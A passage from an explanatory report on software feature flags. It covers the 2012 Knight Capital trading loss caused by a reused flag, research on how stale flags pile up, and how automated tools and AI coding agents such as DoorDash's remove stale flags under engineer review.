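# After 2005: the counting happens elsewhere, so filled stays at 0
while filled < parent.shares:
    send_child_order(parent)
```

The fault did no harm for seven years because nobody used Power Peg.

The New York Stock Exchange planned to open its Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for small investors' orders, on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part. The engineers meant to delete Power Peg, put the new code in its place and reuse Power Peg's flag to start it. The flag was sent with each order rather than set in a flag service, and SMARS gave an order special handling if its flag was "yes".

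According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, the engineers reused Power Peg's flag because each order had a fixed number of bits for such options and every bit already had a meaning. They chose Power Peg's because nobody needed it any more.

Knight deployed the new version to a few servers at a time from 27 July. A technician did not copy it to one of the eight, and Knight had no rule that a second person should check. *The Knight Capital Disaster* blames a script that skipped a server under maintenance and still reported success. Either way, Knight began the day with two versions of SMARS in production:

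| Code on the server | Order with the flag at "no" | Order with the flag at "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New version (seven servers) | Ordinary handling | The retail code runs correctly |
| Old version (one server) | Ordinary handling | Power Peg runs and does not stop |

The two versions differ only in the last column, so several days of ordinary trading could not expose the problem. Knight reportedly tried some retail orders on a live server beforehand, but that server had the new version. Like Google with its quota checks in June 2025, Knight had deployed the code gradually and then activated it everywhere at once.

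### The 45 minutes

The first sign of trouble came at 8:01, when pre-market retail orders reached SMARS. One of Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to find the fault afterwards.

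After 9:30, the eighth server passed 212 parent orders to Power Peg. The server sent millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per customer order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

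Stopping the software does not undo its trades, just as it does not undo the payments and emails discussed earlier. The Trade, an industry magazine, reported that the exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. Knight had to sell or buy back almost everything else at whatever price it could get.

Published figures for the loss vary. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012) quotes the firm's first estimate of about $440 million before tax. Knight Capital Group (2012) raised the estimate to $461.1 million in October. Some writers give nearly $400 million, which is close to the firm's after-tax loss of $389.9 million for the whole quarter.

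### Why going back to the old version made it worse

While SMARS was still trading, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which returned them to the old version. Orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", which now started Power Peg on all eight servers. If the flagged orders were spread evenly across the servers, the rollback raised the share that went wrong from one in eight to all of them.

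The old version had run for years without this fault, so the engineers had good reason to think it was safe. But nobody had sent it an order with that flag in those years. A version's record shows only how it handled the orders and settings it received at the time, and the rest of Knight's system had since begun using the flag for something else.

Setting the flag to "no" on new orders would have been a better response, because both versions handled such orders correctly. But parent orders that Power Peg had already accepted would probably have kept producing trades until someone stopped the eighth server. To try this, the engineers would also have needed to suspect the retail code. *The Knight Capital Disaster* says they first shut off new and experimental trading algorithms and left retail trading on, because it seemed proven.

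Amazon's rule for changing the format of data that programs exchange is to first update the programs that read the data, then the programs that write it. To undo the change, engineers roll back the writers first. At Knight, SMARS read the flag and other systems set it. Under Amazon's rule, Knight would have stopped those systems from sending "yes" before changing SMARS.

### The limit that was not connected

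Knight had several controls on orders before they reached SMARS but few on the orders it sent out. One control limited order prices to within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not apply to orders received before the market opened for the opening auction, which included these 212. The SEC also found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally. Staff could stop trading by hand but had no rule for when to do so. *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that they stopped it at 10:15 with what it calls a kill switch.

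The unwanted shares collected in an account to which Knight had assigned a limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected the account to any system that could block orders, so nothing happened when it passed the limit. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares had come from.

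A rough calculation shows how early an automatic stop could have acted:

```text
Total position:    $3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion
Average growth:    $6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second
Time to reach $2 million:     about 1 second
Time to reach $200 million:   about 80 seconds
```

The position probably grew more slowly before the rollback, so the real times would have been somewhat longer. But a limit a hundred times higher than Knight's would still have stopped SMARS within minutes. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its final position, and 7% of $200 million is $14 million.

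Such a limit can also stop legitimate trading on a busy day, which is a reason to set it well above normal levels. The SEC suggests a more exact check that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and SMARS has already bought 1,000, any further purchase for that customer is a mistake. Knight had the information for this check in the part of its system that recorded that the orders were complete.

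### Which single change would have helped most?

The loss required four conditions: Power Peg was still on the servers, Knight had reused its flag for another purpose, one server had missed the update, and no automatic limit could stop the router. The fault in Power Peg's counting made the loss far larger. The table shows what would probably have happened if Knight had changed only one of these things.

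| Change | Effect on the morning of 1 August | Effect of a later rollback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete Power Peg years earlier | The eighth server has no Power Peg to start | Safe |
| Give the retail code its own flag | No order asks for Power Peg | Safe |
| Check all eight servers | The retail code runs on all of them | All eight servers start Power Peg |
| Retest and repair Power Peg in 2005 | Some orders get the wrong handling, but each stops when complete | The same, on all eight servers |
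| Halt SMARS at a limit | The fault occurs and trading soon stops | Trading stops again |

As the SEC says, a simple double-check of the deployment could have averted the events of that day, but it would not have removed the risk created by reusing the flag. Even with all eight servers updated correctly, any rollback for an unrelated reason in the following weeks would have started Power Peg on every server unless someone first turned off the flag.

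A separate flag would have been the best preventive measure, because it would have protected Knight against both the missed server and the rollback without anyone having to find and remove nine-year-old code. But if the bits really had run out, Knight would have had to change the format of every order, which is also risky when servers run different versions.

The automatic limit would not have prevented the fault, but it is the only change in the table that would also work against a completely different fault. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to trade at the market open and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but, according to the SEC, did not consider whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from other systems. A firm that responded to the August 2012 failure only by banning the reuse of flags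 would be making the same mistake.

### Allspaw's objection

In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, John Allspaw, who works in web operations, warns engineers not to treat the order as an explanation of the accident. A regulator compares what a firm did with what the rules required, but engineers who want to prevent another accident need to know why people's decisions made sense to them at the time, which the order says almost nothing about.

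Much of the order lists things that Knight failed to do. Allspaw calls such statements counterfactuals because they describe events that did not happen. The order mentions 97 unread emails but does not report whether the system had often sent similar ones, which would have made ignoring them normal. It also does not explain why the technician was confident that all eight servers had the new code. Allspaw also asks whether readers would judge Knight's precautions so harshly if the same errors had cost $1,000.

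Richard Cook, a co-author of *Behind Human Error*, replied under the post that no inquiry could fully escape hindsight bias. In experiments, people who know how something turned out judge the earlier decisions differently, even after being warned about the bias. Another reader, JC, defended the regulator, arguing that hindsight had little to do with its findings because its 2010 rule already required brokers to put limits at the point where orders reach the market. Allspaw answered that the rule requires only "appropriate" limits, and that ten trading firms would give ten answers about what is appropriate. JC's argument is stronger in Knight's case, because the firm had already chosen a limit for the account but hadn't connected it to the router.

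Allspaw's objection is a good reason to distrust any lesson that just tells engineers to be more careful. The technician may have relied on a script that reported success, and the engineers who removed the new code were doing what their profession normally recommends. The objection applies less to the account of the flag. Two versions of SMARS read the same bit differently, so a "yes" was bound to produce two different results, whatever anyone at Knight was thinking. But a team that wants to ban flag reuse still needs to know why engineers do it. If they reuse flags because new ones are hard to get, the ban will fail until that changes.

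### Three rules for reusing and removing flags

The first rule is never to reuse an old flag's name or bit for something new. Unleash's *Feature flags* warns that if a team deletes a flag and later creates another with the same name, the new flag may reactivate old code that still refers to that name. CloudBees' *Deleting feature flags* says nobody can reuse a deleted flag's name. LaunchDarkly's *Archiving old flags* advises against deleting flags because deletion frees the name, while archiving keeps it reserved.

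Unleash's *Use unique names across all applications* recommends keeping one list of names for the whole organisation. Unleash can also require names to follow a pattern, such as `blue.fast-checkout.64`, which contains a team, a feature and a ticket number. Two features are unlikely to share all three. These safeguards cover only flags stored in the flag service, and Knight's flag was stored elsewhere. A team has to keep its own list of such flags, which can be bits in messages, settings in files or columns in databases.

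Second, if a team must reuse a flag, it should delete the old code everywhere before any new code reads the flag. Knight tried to do both in one deployment. If it had used two, the first would have installed a version of SMARS that ignored the flag, and a server that missed only the second would have kept ignoring it.

The team must confirm the deletion on each server, because a deployment tool may report success before every server has the new version. Amazon notes that many tools can be set to treat a deployment as successful once a minimum number of servers are healthy, so its engineers check every one. The team should also include servers that are switched off or under repair. This check is nearly impossible for mobile apps because old versions stay on customers' phones for years, so a company should never reuse a flag that its apps read.

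Third, before turning on a flag, the team should check what the flag would do in every version that a rollback could restore. In the two-deployment plan, rolling back one version is safe, but rolling back two restores Power Peg. If an old version is dangerous with the flag on, the rollback instructions should start with turning the flag off, and the team should delete that version from its deployment tool once the version is no longer needed.

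### How a coding agent could repeat the error

A coding agent that needs a flag may search for an existing one, and some tools have encouraged it to reuse what it finds. Unleash offers an MCP server, a program that gives AI agents access to a service's operations through the Model Context Protocol. In the version documented in January 2026, its `detect_flag` tool looked for flags in the files the agent was changing, in the project's recent history and among flags with similar names. It scored the best match from 0 to 1 and recommended reuse at 0.7 or above. If the agent tried to create a flag whose name already existed, the suggested fixes were to choose another name or reuse the existing flag.

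Casalboni (2025), in *Accelerate Development with the Unleash MCP server*, says that `detect_flag` promotes reuse, but also warns that reusing an old name can reactivate an outdated feature. Both can be true if reuse means putting more of the same feature behind its existing flag, such as the server code behind a new checkout page. Knight instead gave an old flag a second meaning. The tool was supposed to tell these two kinds of reuse apart, but similar names and nearby code are weak evidence for this, because new code often replaces an older feature with a similar purpose in the same file, where a search would find the old feature's flag.

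Suppose a shop once had a flag called `express-refunds`, which paid small refunds without waiting for the goods. The shop gave up the idea, turned the flag off and deleted the code from its website. It forgot a nightly job in another repository. Two years later someone asks an agent to build a faster refund page, and the agent finds the flag:

```python
# Website: new code, written by the agent
if flags.get("express-refunds", fallback=False):
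    show_fast_refund_page(order)

# Nightly job: old code, in a repository the agent has not opened
if flags.get("express-refunds", fallback=False):
    pay_without_waiting_for_goods(order)
```

The agent's tests pass because they cover only the website. When the team turns on the flag, the nightly job starts refunding customers for goods they have not returned. Rolling back the website would remove the new page but leave the job running, because the flag would still be on. Turning off the flag would stop both, but someone would first have to connect the missing money with a change to a web page.

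Agents also reuse existing code without such a tool, though not consistently. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of requests on real projects and checked whether they called existing functions that would have done part of the work. The best combination of model and agent software called about three-quarters of the suitable functions in the original project, and the weakest model called about half. The study did not look at flags, but it suggests an agent could reuse an old flag even if no tool recommended it.

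It also found that agents read less as the work goes on, opening an average of 83.6% of the relevant project code at the first request and 35.4% at the fifth. An agent that has read so little could easily reuse a flag without checking everything the flag controls. Teams that tell agents to reuse existing code to reduce duplication should make an exception for flags.

Unleash has since dropped `detect_flag`. In the current version, Unleash says, an agent searches for flags by name or tag and decides for itself whether to reuse one. The agent can also revive an archived flag, which starts switched off. When someone turns it on, any old code that still reads it will run. Customers can still keep the earlier version, which recommends reuse.

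A team can tell its agents to create a new flag for each new feature, with the ticket number in the name. Setting the flag service to reject previously used names is more reliable, because it works even when an agent ignores the instruction. Neither measure stops an agent from putting new code behind an old flag that still exists, since that requires no new name. An automatic check can compare each pull request with the list of flags and require a person to approve any new use of a flag that the pull request did not create. Unleash lists flags that running programs look up but that no longer exist in the service. If a proposed name is on that list, some program still contains code for it.

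## How do flags become stale, and what does flag debt cost?

A flag becomes stale when the team has made the decision it was added for but left it in the code. Flags pile up because removing one takes work and carries some risk, while leaving it rarely causes immediate trouble. The problems come later, often for other people. Stale flags make code harder to read and test, can affect other flags in unplanned ways, and leave old code in place that a single flag change could run.

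### From creation to neglect

Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues divide a flag's life into five phases: deciding whether to use one, designing it, adding it to the code, existence and clean-up. Suppose a developer adds `new-search` in January and creates a ticket to remove it later. By March the new search is on for everyone and working well, so the flag is stale. Cleaning up means deleting the if-statement, the old search function, its tests and the flag's entry in the flag service. But the developer is already working on another feature, and moves to another team in the autumn. The next person to find the flag can't tell whether anyone still relies on it, and leaves it alone.

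Nadel explains in *The Hidden Cost of Feature Flags* that after removing a flag's if-statement, a developer has to delete the code that only the off path called, then any code that only that code called, until no unused code is left. Developers may also have to agree on deadlines with other teams, and do the work even when managers see no value in it.

Users notice nothing when a developer removes a flag correctly, but deleting something a program still needs causes an outage in code that had worked. GrowthBook, which sells a flag service, lists fear of this mistake as one reason flags stay, because developers can't see everywhere a flag appears.

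*On the Removal of Feature Toggles* (Hoyos, Abdalkareem and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 61 practitioners, of whom 77% said they removed flags once the feature was stable in production and 16% mentioned regular audits. Some had no system. One noticed after a while that a flag was only ever in one state, and removed it while changing something else. Engineers on one of the study's open-source projects removed flags when they had time.

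Age alone doesn't make a flag stale. Hoyos and colleagues also examined 12 Python projects, where 75% of flag code disappeared within 49 weeks. Of 103 flags that lasted longer, 64% were meant to be long-term, 19% were meant to be temporary, and the purpose of the rest was unclear. A team that deleted every flag over a year old would therefore lose many it wanted to keep, including kill switches.

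### How many flags stay behind?

Xhevahire Tërnava's *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* measured how flags accumulated in Kubernetes and GitLab. Both projects define most of their flags in a few known places, so Tërnava searched the history of those files for added or deleted lines or files. Tërnava then checked the results by hand for ten flags from each project and compared the final totals with the projects' own lists.

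| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | January 2017 to August 2025 | July 2020 to August 2025 |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Flags active at the end | 155 | 403 |
| Active flags as a share of those added | 26% | 12% |
| Median lifespan | 734 days | 185 days |

The study reports that removals lag behind additions by about 35% in Kubernetes and 13% in GitLab. These percentages compare monthly averages. Kubernetes developers added 5.85 flags a month and removed 4.35, so additions exceeded removals by about 35%. The share of flags left behind is lower, at 26% in Kubernetes and 12% in GitLab.

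The median lifespans account for flags that are still in the code, whose final age is unknown. Kubernetes flags last four times as long as GitLab's, but Kubernetes releases less often, and a typical flag in both projects lasts about six releases. Kubernetes moves features through experimental stages before declaring them finished, so a two-year-old flag there may be on schedule. Neglect is more likely for the eight Kubernetes flags and 25 GitLab flags that are older than any flag their project has removed. One of the eight has controlled an experimental feature since 2019.

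Reorganising the code can distort these counts. If a developer moves a flag's definition to another line, the search finds one removal and one addition, although the flag itself hasn't changed. Kubernetes developers rewrote the definitions of 65 flags in 2019, sorted 112 into alphabetical order in 2022 and moved another 34 in 2025. If the study counted each of these as both an addition and a removal, the corrected figures are:

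```text
Moved or rewritten:   65 + 112 + 34 = 211
Really added:         603 − 211 = 392
Really removed:       448 − 211 = 237
Share still active:   155 / 392 ≈ 40%
```

On this estimate, 40% of Kubernetes flags remained in the code, not 26%, and additions exceeded removals by 65%, not 35%. Tërnava says the reorganisations have little effect on lifespans, because moved flags keep their original creation dates. But the study's chart of lifespans includes 447 of the 448 Kubernetes flags counted as removed, so it seems to treat moves as removals. Kubernetes flags may therefore last even longer than the study reports.

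GitLab's average growth rate, by contrast, overstates its recent growth. The study's average of 79 flags a year includes a migration in late 2020 that brought 222 existing flags into the main code at once. GitLab had 335 active flags at the end of that year and 403 in August 2025, an increase of about 15 a year. The study's benchmark rates GitLab's growth as "critical", but the rate since 2020, just over one flag a month, would count as "sustainable".

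Both projects have written rules for removing flags, and less organised teams may do worse. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 53% of Google Chrome's release flags stayed for more than ten releases.

### Harder code and untested combinations

A stale flag usually adds little code. Rahman (2023), in *Feature Toggle Usage Patterns*, counted about 3,100 flags in Chromium and found that dead ones covered an average of four lines each. The larger burden is working out what the program does, because a developer who reads an if-statement has to look up the flag's state elsewhere to know which path runs. The search takes longer when flags are nested, and nested flags in Chromium typically appeared in five files. These figures don't measure how many hours developers lose to stale flags.

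Flags save developers work while a feature is unfinished. Prutchi and colleagues found that merging code branches took less effort after projects adopted flags. A stale flag no longer provides that benefit, but developers still have to account for it when they read and test the code.

A program with *n* on/off flags has 2ⁿ possible states, so each extra flag doubles the number. Three flags give eight states. Imagine that a shop has flags for a new search, a dark colour scheme and a new refund calculation. The search and the colour scheme both affect the results page, so the team should test all four combinations of those two. The refund flag affects neither, and the team can test both of its states during the same four runs:

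| Run | New search | Dark colours | New refunds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

These four runs cover every combination of any two flags, so they would also catch an unexpected fault between refunds and search. They could miss a fault that occurs only when all three flags are in particular states. Most of the 2ⁿ states don't matter, because most flags control unrelated code and many states never occur in production.

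Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, recommends testing only two states, one with the flags that the team expects to be on in the next release and one with every flag on. This takes little testing, but it can miss faults that appear when one flag is on and another is off. Turning off a kill switch usually creates such a mixture, so a team that relies on flags for reversal should also test the current production settings with each flag flipped in turn. For ten flags, that takes 11 runs, including one with the settings unchanged, while testing every combination would take 1,024. For GitLab's 403 flags it takes 404 runs, and deleting each stale flag saves one. These tests still wouldn't show what happens if engineers have to flip two flags during the same incident.

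### Flags that depend on other flags

*On the Interaction of Feature Toggles* (Tërnava, Lesoil and colleagues, 2022) found that, in five open-source projects, 7% of flags interacted with another flag and 33% with some other condition in the code. The number of interactions grew by an average of 22% over time.

Microsoft Office has about 12,000 active flags, which make 72 million possible pairs. In *Discovering Feature Flag Interdependencies in Microsoft Office*, Schröder, Kevic and colleagues (2022) looked for pairs where one flag's state determines whether Office reads the other. For example, Office might check a dark-mode flag only when a new design is on. The code was too varied to search directly, so the researchers used a week of logs from about 80,000 sessions a day. If Office read flag B just after flag A when A was on, but not when A was off, B probably depended on A.

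They found 593 likely pairs involving 612 flags, about 5% of the flags in the logs. When they checked a sample against the source code, about 90% of pairs at this confidence level were real. The method probably misses many other pairs, because it covered only flags that the program read within a microsecond of each other. It also can't detect flags that interact through data, as in the earlier example of refunds saved in cents.

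Most of the flags in these studies don't seem to interact, as developers often assume, but in a program as large as Office, even 5% means hundreds of flags. Schröder and colleagues had often seen untested interactions cause unwanted behaviour. One group contained 102 connected flags, most of which depended on a single flag. If a team builds new features inside the code that an old flag controls, turning off that flag also turns off the new features. A list of known dependencies would let an engineer check for this before changing a flag.

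### Old code that can run again

Deleting a stale flag and its off path also prevents the old code from running by accident. Old code left in place can run when someone reuses the flag, as at Knight Capital, or when the flag service fails and a newly started program falls back to "off".

This risk is hard to estimate. Most stale flags never cause an incident, so a team that counts past incidents may decide that clean-up isn't worth the time. But the possible loss depends on what the old code can do. A forgotten flag that controls a button colour can wait, while one that can restart an old payment system deserves attention even if an accident is unlikely.

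### Which preventive practices work?

Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues surveyed 20 people from companies that use flags, and clean-up practices were the least common of the four groups they asked about:

| Practice | Respondents using it, out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| Limit the number of flags | 10 |
| Create a ticket for removing each flag | 9 |
| Track flags that nobody uses | 9 |
| Send automatic reminders | 4 |
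| Write the removal code when adding the flag | 4 |
| Turn the flag into a permanent setting | 2 |
| Make a test or the program fail after a deadline | 1 |

The survey is small and predates coding agents. It covers what companies do but not whether those practices reduce the number of stale flags, and the researchers decline to call any practice the best.

Reminders to remove stale flags have a poor record. GrowthBook reports that Jonathan Schneider's team at Netflix gave engineers reports and dashboards listing code to clean up. The engineers ignored them because nobody owned the flags and everyone was under pressure to ship features. When Schneider asked how to help, they answered, "Do the work for me, otherwise I've got something else to do." Schneider now runs a company that sells automated code changes, so the story suits its business, but people with nothing to sell describe the same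 problem. One practitioner quoted by Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues had seen clients keep a removal ticket at the top of the next fortnight's work for six months, saying "it's always next week". DoorDash automatically sends removal tickets to each flag's creator, but *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that the company's backlog is still growing. Reminders help people who have forgotten, but these engineers knew about the work and had more urgent things to do.

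Each flag needs a named owner, but naming one doesn't ensure that the flag gets removed. Only seven of the 20 respondents kept records of details such as who owned each flag. A team is a better owner than an individual, because individuals leave. The company InVision puts a ticket number in each flag's name, which also identifies the team that should remove it. Even so, one of its developers admitted that flags piled up between occasional purges.

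Expiry dates make it possible to check for overdue flags automatically. Kubernetes developers write the planned removal version beside a flag's definition, for example "remove in 1.36". A test can then fail when a temporary flag is overdue:

```python
def test_no_overdue_flags():
    overdue = [f.name for f in ALL_FLAGS
               if f.kind in ("release", "experiment")
               and f.remove_by < today()]
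    assert overdue == []
```

Some teams go further and stop the program from starting after a flag's expiry date. One practitioner called such deadlines "very extreme", though they force teams to act. In production, this check would cause an outage just because an old flag was still in the code, so it belongs in the tests. A failing test could still block an urgent fix on the day a flag expires. A safer version blocks only changes that add another flag. The expiry date should never flip the flag, since that would change what users see without anyone deciding to.

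A limit on the number of flags works similarly. When a team reaches it, developers have to remove an old flag before they can add a new one, so clean-up becomes part of shipping the next feature. This addresses the lack of reward for clean-up better than a reminder does. But a strict limit can encourage people to delete a useful kill switch, put two features behind one flag, or reuse an old flag, as Knight's engineers did. The limit should therefore cover only release and experiment flags, and the team should ban reuse separately.

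Developers can also write the code change that removes a flag when they add the flag, while they still remember every place it affects. One developer said this worked well for their team. The prepared change needs updating if the surrounding code changes, so this approach suits a two-week rollout better than a year-long one.

The practitioners' accounts support measures that stop developers from putting off removing flags, and a limit combined with a test for overdue flags would do that. A proper trial would introduce these measures in some teams but not others, then compare how many settled flags remained after a year.

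### Do coding agents speed up the build-up?

When the number of flags is steady, it equals the number added each month multiplied by the average number of months that each one stays. GitLab had an average of 394 active flags and added 55.5 a month, so a flag stayed for about 7.1 months. If coding agents tripled the additions to 167 a month, the result would depend on what happened to removals:

```text
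Flags stay as long as before:      167 × 7.1 ≈ 1,190 active flags
Removals stay at 49 a month:       167 − 49 = 118 more flags each month
Team keeps the total at 394:       394 / 167 ≈ 2.4 months per flag
```

A much smaller increase would also matter. Faros found that developers merged 16.2% more pull requests when their teams used AI most heavily. If GitLab's new flags rose by the same proportion, developers would add nine more each month. Unless they also removed more, this would add over 100 flags a year to GitLab's total, which has recently grown by only about 15 a year.

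How many flags a team adds as its pull requests increase depends on its rules for using them. Four of the 20 respondents to a survey by Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues always added a flag for a new or changed feature. A team that does this would add about twice as many flags for twice as many features, whoever writes the code. A team that reserves flags for risky changes would see a smaller rise.

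Nobody appears to have published a count of the flags that agents create. Tërnava leaves the effect of AI-assisted development to future research. The study's data end in August 2025, when GitLab's total was levelling off and before agents started most of the deployments on Vercel. The scripts are public, so researchers could extend the count to 2026 and separate the flags added by agents from those added by people.

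Research on other kinds of debt gives some reason for concern. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found a 25% increase in code complexity in open-source projects that adopted Cursor. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) traced problems introduced by 302,600 AI-written commits (saved code changes) in 6,299 repositories. According to the summary in *Strategic Technical Debt* (2026), a substantial share of these problems remained in the latest version of the code. Neither study counted flags, and a team may have good reasons to keep a flag, unlike a coding fault.

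*Strategic Technical Debt* argues that shortcuts should become less attractive as code gets easier to produce, since doing the work properly gets easier too. It expects debt to grow anyway, because teams take shortcuts faster than they can judge which ones are worth taking. Flags fit this argument because an agent can add one in seconds, but someone still has to decide when the rollout has succeeded and whether the switch is worth keeping.

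Agents also complicate flag ownership. If reminders go to a flag's creator and the creator is an agent's account, no person receives them. A team can require each new flag to have a responsible team, a type and a removal date, and reject pull requests that omit any of these. Developers often skip these details because they are tedious to fill in, but an agent can add them and write the overdue test in the same pull request.

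## Can AI agents remove stale flags safely?

AI agents can do most of the work of removing a stale flag. In 2026, engineers at the delivery company DoorDash accepted 45 of 50 removals prepared by agents. Automated tests catch many editing mistakes, but they help little if the agent keeps the wrong behaviour or removes a flag that the team still needs.

### The order of removal

Suppose `new-search` has been on for everyone since March. To remove it, an engineer or agent has to:

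1. Find out which value to keep, in this case "on".
2. Replace every check of the flag with that value, so that `search` always calls `new_search`.
3. Delete `old_search` and any other code that only the off path used.
4. Delete the tests of the old search and correct any others that set the flag.
5. Deploy the new version to every server.
6. Archive the flag in the flag service.

According to Harness' *Archive a feature flag*, when someone archives a flag, the flag service stops sending its definition to programs but keeps its settings and history. If a program still checks the flag, it treats the flag as off with Unleash, but uses the fallback value in its own code with LaunchDarkly and Vercel.

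If someone archives `new-search` before removing it from the code, the program gets `False` with all three services, and every user goes back to the old search. LaunchDarkly's *Reducing technical debt from feature flags* warns that fallback values often still point to the old behaviour at this stage. Archiving an inverted kill switch such as `killswitch.new-pricing` too early can restart the faulty code that the switch had disabled.

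A rollback can restore a version that still reads the flag, so the team should leave the flag on until it no longer expects to restore one of those versions. Mobile apps may need the flag for years.

A team that archives a flag too early can usually restore it, but the flag service Eppo makes archiving permanent. Deletion is riskier, because LaunchDarkly can't restore a deleted flag.

### Removing flags with fixed rules

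Uber automated the editing years before coding agents could do it. Its tool, Piranha, requires the flag's name, the behaviour to keep and the name of the flag's author (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020, *Introducing Piranha*). Piranha turns the source code into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure, and looks for calls to the standard functions that read flags. It replaces each call with true or false and simplifies the result, for example by reducing an if-statement whose condition is always true to the code inside it. It also deletes tests labelled as covering the behaviour being removed. Every week Uber ran Piranha on flags that looked stale and sent each proposed change to the flag's author.

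Between December 2017 and May 2019, Piranha produced changes for 1,381 flags, about 17% of Uber's total. More than 85% of the changes compiled and passed their tests, and engineers merged 65% without editing them. The pass rate ranged from 99% for Objective-C to 71% for Java, according to InfoQ (2020).

Uber later built PolyglotPiranha, which handles several programming languages with one set of tools. *A Lightweight Polyglot Code Transformation Language* (Ketkar, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool opened 4,701 pull requests between April and November 2023, and that 58% of them passed every automatic check. The researchers examined 233 of the failures. Most had failed a test or left unused code behind, but in 23 cases the tool had deleted too much and the program no longer compiled.

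Fixed rules have more trouble when developers hide the flag behind other functions. Here is the search example in that style:

```python
# keys.py
NEW_SEARCH = "new-search"

# feature_flags.py
class FeatureFlags:
    def use_new_search(self):
        return self.client.get(NEW_SEARCH, fallback=False)

# search.py
def search(self, query):
    if self.feature_flags.use_new_search():
        return new_search(query)
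    return old_search(query)
```

The last file contains the if-statement but not the flag's name or the call that reads it. A tool has to work out that `NEW_SEARCH` is the flag, that `use_new_search` returns its value, and that the object in `search.py` is the one with that function.

Piranha can follow a simple wrapper function, and Ketkar and colleagues show PolyglotPiranha following one from a Java file into a Kotlin file. But PolyglotPiranha matches function calls by name and number of arguments, so if several classes have a function called `use_new_search`, it may fail to identify which one the program will run. The original Piranha also didn't support flags that return numbers, because they were rarer and would have taken much more work.

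### DoorDash's agents

DoorDash's services use the three-file arrangement shown above. According to *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the company had over 56,000 flags in about 623 code repositories, and 1,659 of the flags were stale in May 2026. DoorDash estimates that an engineer needs one to two hours to remove each flag, so clearing the backlog would take roughly 1,700 to 3,300 hours.

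In DoorDash's system, an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 first collects the removal tickets, searches the code for each flag and proposes a value to keep. The agent could choose the wrong value if it relied on the code alone. In the search example, the fallback value is `False` although everyone in production has the new search. The agent therefore uses MCP to get each flag's live state from DoorDash's experimentation platform. If a flag is on for 0% of users because the team abandoned the feature, the agent proposes keeping the old behaviour.

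An engineer then confirms the flag's value before any agent edits the code. *Automating Feature-Flag Cleanup at Scale with a Multi-Agent LLM System* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) gives the example of an experiment that reached 60% of users before the team abandoned it. Neither value is obviously right, so the engineer has to decide whether to finish the rollout, reverse it or leave the flag alone.

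Tests would probably not catch a wrong decision at this step. If an agent keeps the old search by mistake, it will also delete the tests for the new search as obsolete, and the remaining tests will pass.

After the engineer confirms, the system starts a separate Claude Opus 4.6 agent for each flag. Up to four agents work on a repository at once, each in its own copy of the files. In early experiments without separate copies, agents edited the same files and corrupted each other's changes. An agent may open a pull request only after the program builds, the tests pass and a style checker finds no problems. Tests must also run at least 95% of the changed lines. The system stops any agent that takes longer than an hour.

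The study evaluated the 50 most recent removals as of 14 April 2026:

| Difficulty | Flags | Accepted at once | Accepted after revision | Failed | Average time | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 minutes | $2.69 |
| Medium | 18 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 10.4 minutes | $3.46 |
| Complex | 26 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 17.7 minutes | $6.20 |
| All | 50 | 31 | 14 | 5 | 13.8 minutes | $4.79 |

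A simple flag had one on/off check in one or two files. A complex flag had features such as nested if-statements, connections between many files, or tests that needed a lot of rewriting. In all five failures, the agent removed most of the unused code but missed one or two links in a long chain of function calls, and an engineer had to remove the rest.

The study gives two differing accounts of the 14 revisions. Both list six changes with too few tests. The first lists the other eight as having leftover code, while the second, which sorts the flags by difficulty, lists two with leftover variables and six with incorrect changes to tests. The difference matters because a wrongly edited test can let a fault go undetected, whereas leftover code is mostly untidy. Agents have to edit some tests when they remove a flag, so a team can't lock the test files, but it can require that tests of the surviving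 behaviour change only in the lines that set the flag.

At the average cost and time, clearing DoorDash's backlog would take about $7,900 in model fees and 380 hours of agent time. These figures exclude the time engineers spend confirming values and reviewing or repairing the changes, which the study did not measure. Review may well become the bottleneck. When Ketkar and colleagues wrote their paper, 1,410 of PolyglotPiranha's pull requests had passed every check and were still waiting for a reviewer.

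### How much do 50 removals prove?

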